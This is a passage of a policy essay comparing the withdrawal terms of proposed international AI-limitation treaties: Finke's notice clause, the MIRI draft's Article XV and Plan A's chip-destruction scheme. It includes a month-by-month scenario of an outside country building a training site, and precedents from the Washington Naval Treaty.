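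That calculation leaves no margin for delay. If the members noticed the site two months late, the outsider could start training two months before any of them was free to respond. Finke also warns that construction may get faster, especially if the cap is low enough for a smaller site to reach it. If the cap were as low as the MIRI draft's, an outsider could reach it within weeks using a few hundred chips in an existing building, so even four months' notice would be too long.

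Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile and Non-Proliferation treaties. But the Washington treaty allowed withdrawal, and Japan withdrew. The treaty is better evidence for a fixed term during which nobody may leave, which is roughly what Finke's agreement would become without the clause.

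### Leaving without the chips

The MIRI draft has no end date. Article XV uses the arms-control wording but requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must make itself unable to build dangerous AI. It must transfer its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s to a site the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, members may still sabotage or attack its projects if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

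Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than any they could readily find in earlier treaties. They fear that if one country withdrew to race ahead on AI, others would follow. They would also rather see a departing country disarm than see it bombed later.

The cited precedent for continued action against a country that has left is the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. The Council's power to impose them came from the UN Charter, which binds North Korea whether or not it belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The precedent is weak for the United States and China, the two members that matter most, because each can veto a resolution against itself.

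Under Article XV of the draft, a country that withdrew would lose the means to do what the treaty forbids, which is normally the reason for leaving a treaty. It would also be worse off than members, which may keep their chips and run existing models on them under supervision. If Australia left over an unrelated dispute, it would have to shut down or give up nearly every AI data centre on its territory, although it trains no frontier models.

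A government that wanted to race would probably ignore the article. Suppose its chips are worth 100 to it. If it leaves lawfully, it loses all 100. If it leaves unlawfully and keeps the chips, it loses 20 to sanctions and runs some risk that other members will destroy them. It loses less by defying the article unless that risk is above 80 per cent. The risk might be that high for a small country, but nobody would expect it to be for data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

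Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of punishment did not stop North Korea. They mention stronger measures that governments could add, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving their use, or data centres located in third countries, which could seize them. Plan A relies on both.

### Destroying what the deal allowed

Plan A lets the United States and China keep building data centres while they limit how capable their models may become, so a collapse of the deal becomes more dangerous every year. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the two countries were a year from superintelligence when they made the deal in 2029, they might be only a month from it in 2033, because they would have so many more chips. He therefore wants the chips built after the deal to be destroyed if it fails, so that both countries return to roughly where they started.

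Kokotajlo suggests using two methods together. New American chips would need regular codes from China to keep running, and new Chinese chips would need them from the United States. The two countries would also build their new data centres within each other's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, China could seize the sites in Mongolia, though their American staff would presumably wreck the chips first. He thinks this is less likely to start a world war than a missile attack on northern Virginia would be.

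Canadians might not want to host a rival power's data centres on the understanding that someone may one day storm them. Kokotajlo replies that some other country would host them in return for money, part-ownership or a right to see what the data centres were doing. Hosting them could give a country like Mongolia more influence over AI than it would otherwise have.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates how much depends on the destruction. The plan's figures imply that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase would make AI-driven research about five times faster. A leap to superintelligence that would take a year at the start would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that cheated could also use every training method the members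 had published and then banned.

Davidson doubts that the members could detect a breach and respond within days, but he worries most that they would choose not to respond. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres in response, China would have to expect to lose its own. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy new American chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. The United States could do the same to China. Fear of retaliation would therefore stop China from carrying out the punishment on which the deal depends, whereas in nuclear deterrence the same fear stops each side from striking first.

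China would have a further reason to hesitate. By Davidson's figures, it would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States in 2040 under the deal, but only a tenth as much if both countries went back to their old chips.

Hidden chips would matter more after the destruction than before it. According to *Introducing Plan A*, American auditors would have access to at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips. If China's total had grown a hundredfold since the deal, the other 1.5 per cent would be one and a half times as many chips as it had at the start.

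Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but one false alarm could wreck two economies. His other, safer suggestion is for governments to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. There would be much less to destroy if the agreement failed. But more efficient models may be harder for people to understand, and better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

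### An outsider starts to build

Suppose a country outside the agreement starts building a data centre large enough to train a model at the members' limit. Construction takes four months and training takes three. American satellites detect the site after one month, and the president decides to leave the agreement at once.

| Month | Finke's terms | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US gives four months' notice | The US gives 12 months' notice and begins to surrender its chips | The US leaves; each power shuts down the other's new chips |
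| 4 | The outsider starts training while the US must still obey the cap | The outsider starts training | The outsider starts training; the US and China have only their old chips |
| 5 | The US starts a larger training run | The US is a third of the way through its notice period | The US and China race with their old chips |
| 7 | The outsider finishes its model | The outsider finishes its model | The outsider finishes its model |
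| 8 | The US finishes a stronger model | The US still has five months to wait | The race continues |
| 13 | The US has been out for eight months | The US leaves with no large group of AI chips | The race continues |

Finke's clause works roughly as he intended. The outsider matches models the Americans already have, and a month later the Americans move ahead again. If the site took 12 months to build, the United States would be free of the agreement seven months before the outsider could start training. The outcome depends heavily on where the site is. The Carnegie Endowment finds that large data centre projects move fastest in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and slowest in Germany. Germany belongs to NATO and would be a member under Finke's assumptions, but the Emirates might not be.

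But China would read the American notice too. If it gave its own notice a week later, both leading countries would be free of the cap in month 5, before the outsider had trained anything. The race that the agreement was meant to prevent would have restarted because of a half-finished building in a third country.

Under the MIRI draft, the president would have no sensible reason to leave. With three months left before the site opened, the members would stay and use the draft's sanctions against the outsider, or force if those failed, so the length of the notice period would make no difference.

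Leaving would be an even worse choice under Plan A. If a withdrawal happened in 2033, the destruction would cut the members' computing power to about 1 per cent of its previous level. An outsider that had held 1 per cent of the world's total would then have about as much as all the members together. If the members stayed, they would have almost a hundred times as much as the outsider and could raise their shared limit if necessary.

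Article XXI of the Washington Naval Treaty addressed this kind of danger. It let a member that believed changed circumstances had affected its naval security call the others to a conference to reconsider the limits. An AI agreement could require such a meeting within days of a member's request and let the members raise the cap together before anyone gave notice of withdrawal. This would fit Finke's design, since he expects the cap to rise in steps. It would not help if China thought the outsider harmless and refused to change anything, because the United States would still want a way out.

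### Notice and breakout

A longer notice period gives the other members more time to react, but only if the departing country obeys the rules until the period ends. Under a cap on training alone, a government planning a breakout could lawfully buy chips, build data centres and write its software while still a member. Under Finke's terms, it could give notice once everything was ready and start the prohibited training run four months later. If the United States did this, China would not have time to close a seven-month gap.

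Twelve months' notice would be enough on that measure, but not against a member that broke the rules before giving notice, as North Korea apparently did. If Davidson is right about how fast AI could advance in 2033, the race might also be over in two weeks, and a rival that learned of it on the first day could do little with the rest of the notice period.

A country's capabilities on the day it leaves therefore matter more than how long it has waited. It would leave with all its chips under Finke's terms, but with almost none under Article XV, provided that it cooperates. Plan A would let it keep its old chips and everything it had learned from other countries' published research, so even if the destruction succeeded, it would not quite restore the position of 2029. China in particular would have caught up with American methods.

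### Signing what one cannot easily leave

Finke expects governments to prefer an agreement with a plausible way to withdraw, because they may soon change their minds about AI. He thinks they are more likely to break an agreement without one. His argument is strongest when members can't shut down each other's chips, because a member that breaks the agreement then mainly risks its reputation.

The essay *AI 2040* questions whether Plan A is really a deal. It argues that leaders would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite one, since their greatest rival could cripple their economy whenever it was willing to lose its own data centres. The rival might do so for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain from destroying both countries' chips. Chinese leaders might likewise fear that an erratic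 American president would do so. Leaders would also have to rely on experts who often disagree to judge whether an AI project was dangerous, whereas radar can show them that missiles are in the air.

Scher and colleagues could answer that the right to leave is worth little to a government that shares their view of the danger. If superintelligence would kill everyone, no country loses anything by giving up the freedom to build it. But a president who shares that view may be followed by one who doesn't, and the Senate would consider both possibilities when it voted on the treaty.

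A time limit might make strict terms easier to accept. A government that would never accept Article XV indefinitely might accept it for five years, after which it could leave and keep its chips. Five great powers agreed to a similar term in the Washington Naval Treaty, giving up any right to withdraw for almost 15 years. But parties may prepare to exceed the limits as the end approaches. Japan's navy began designing the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever built, in 1934, while the limits were still in force, and started construction within a year of their expiry.
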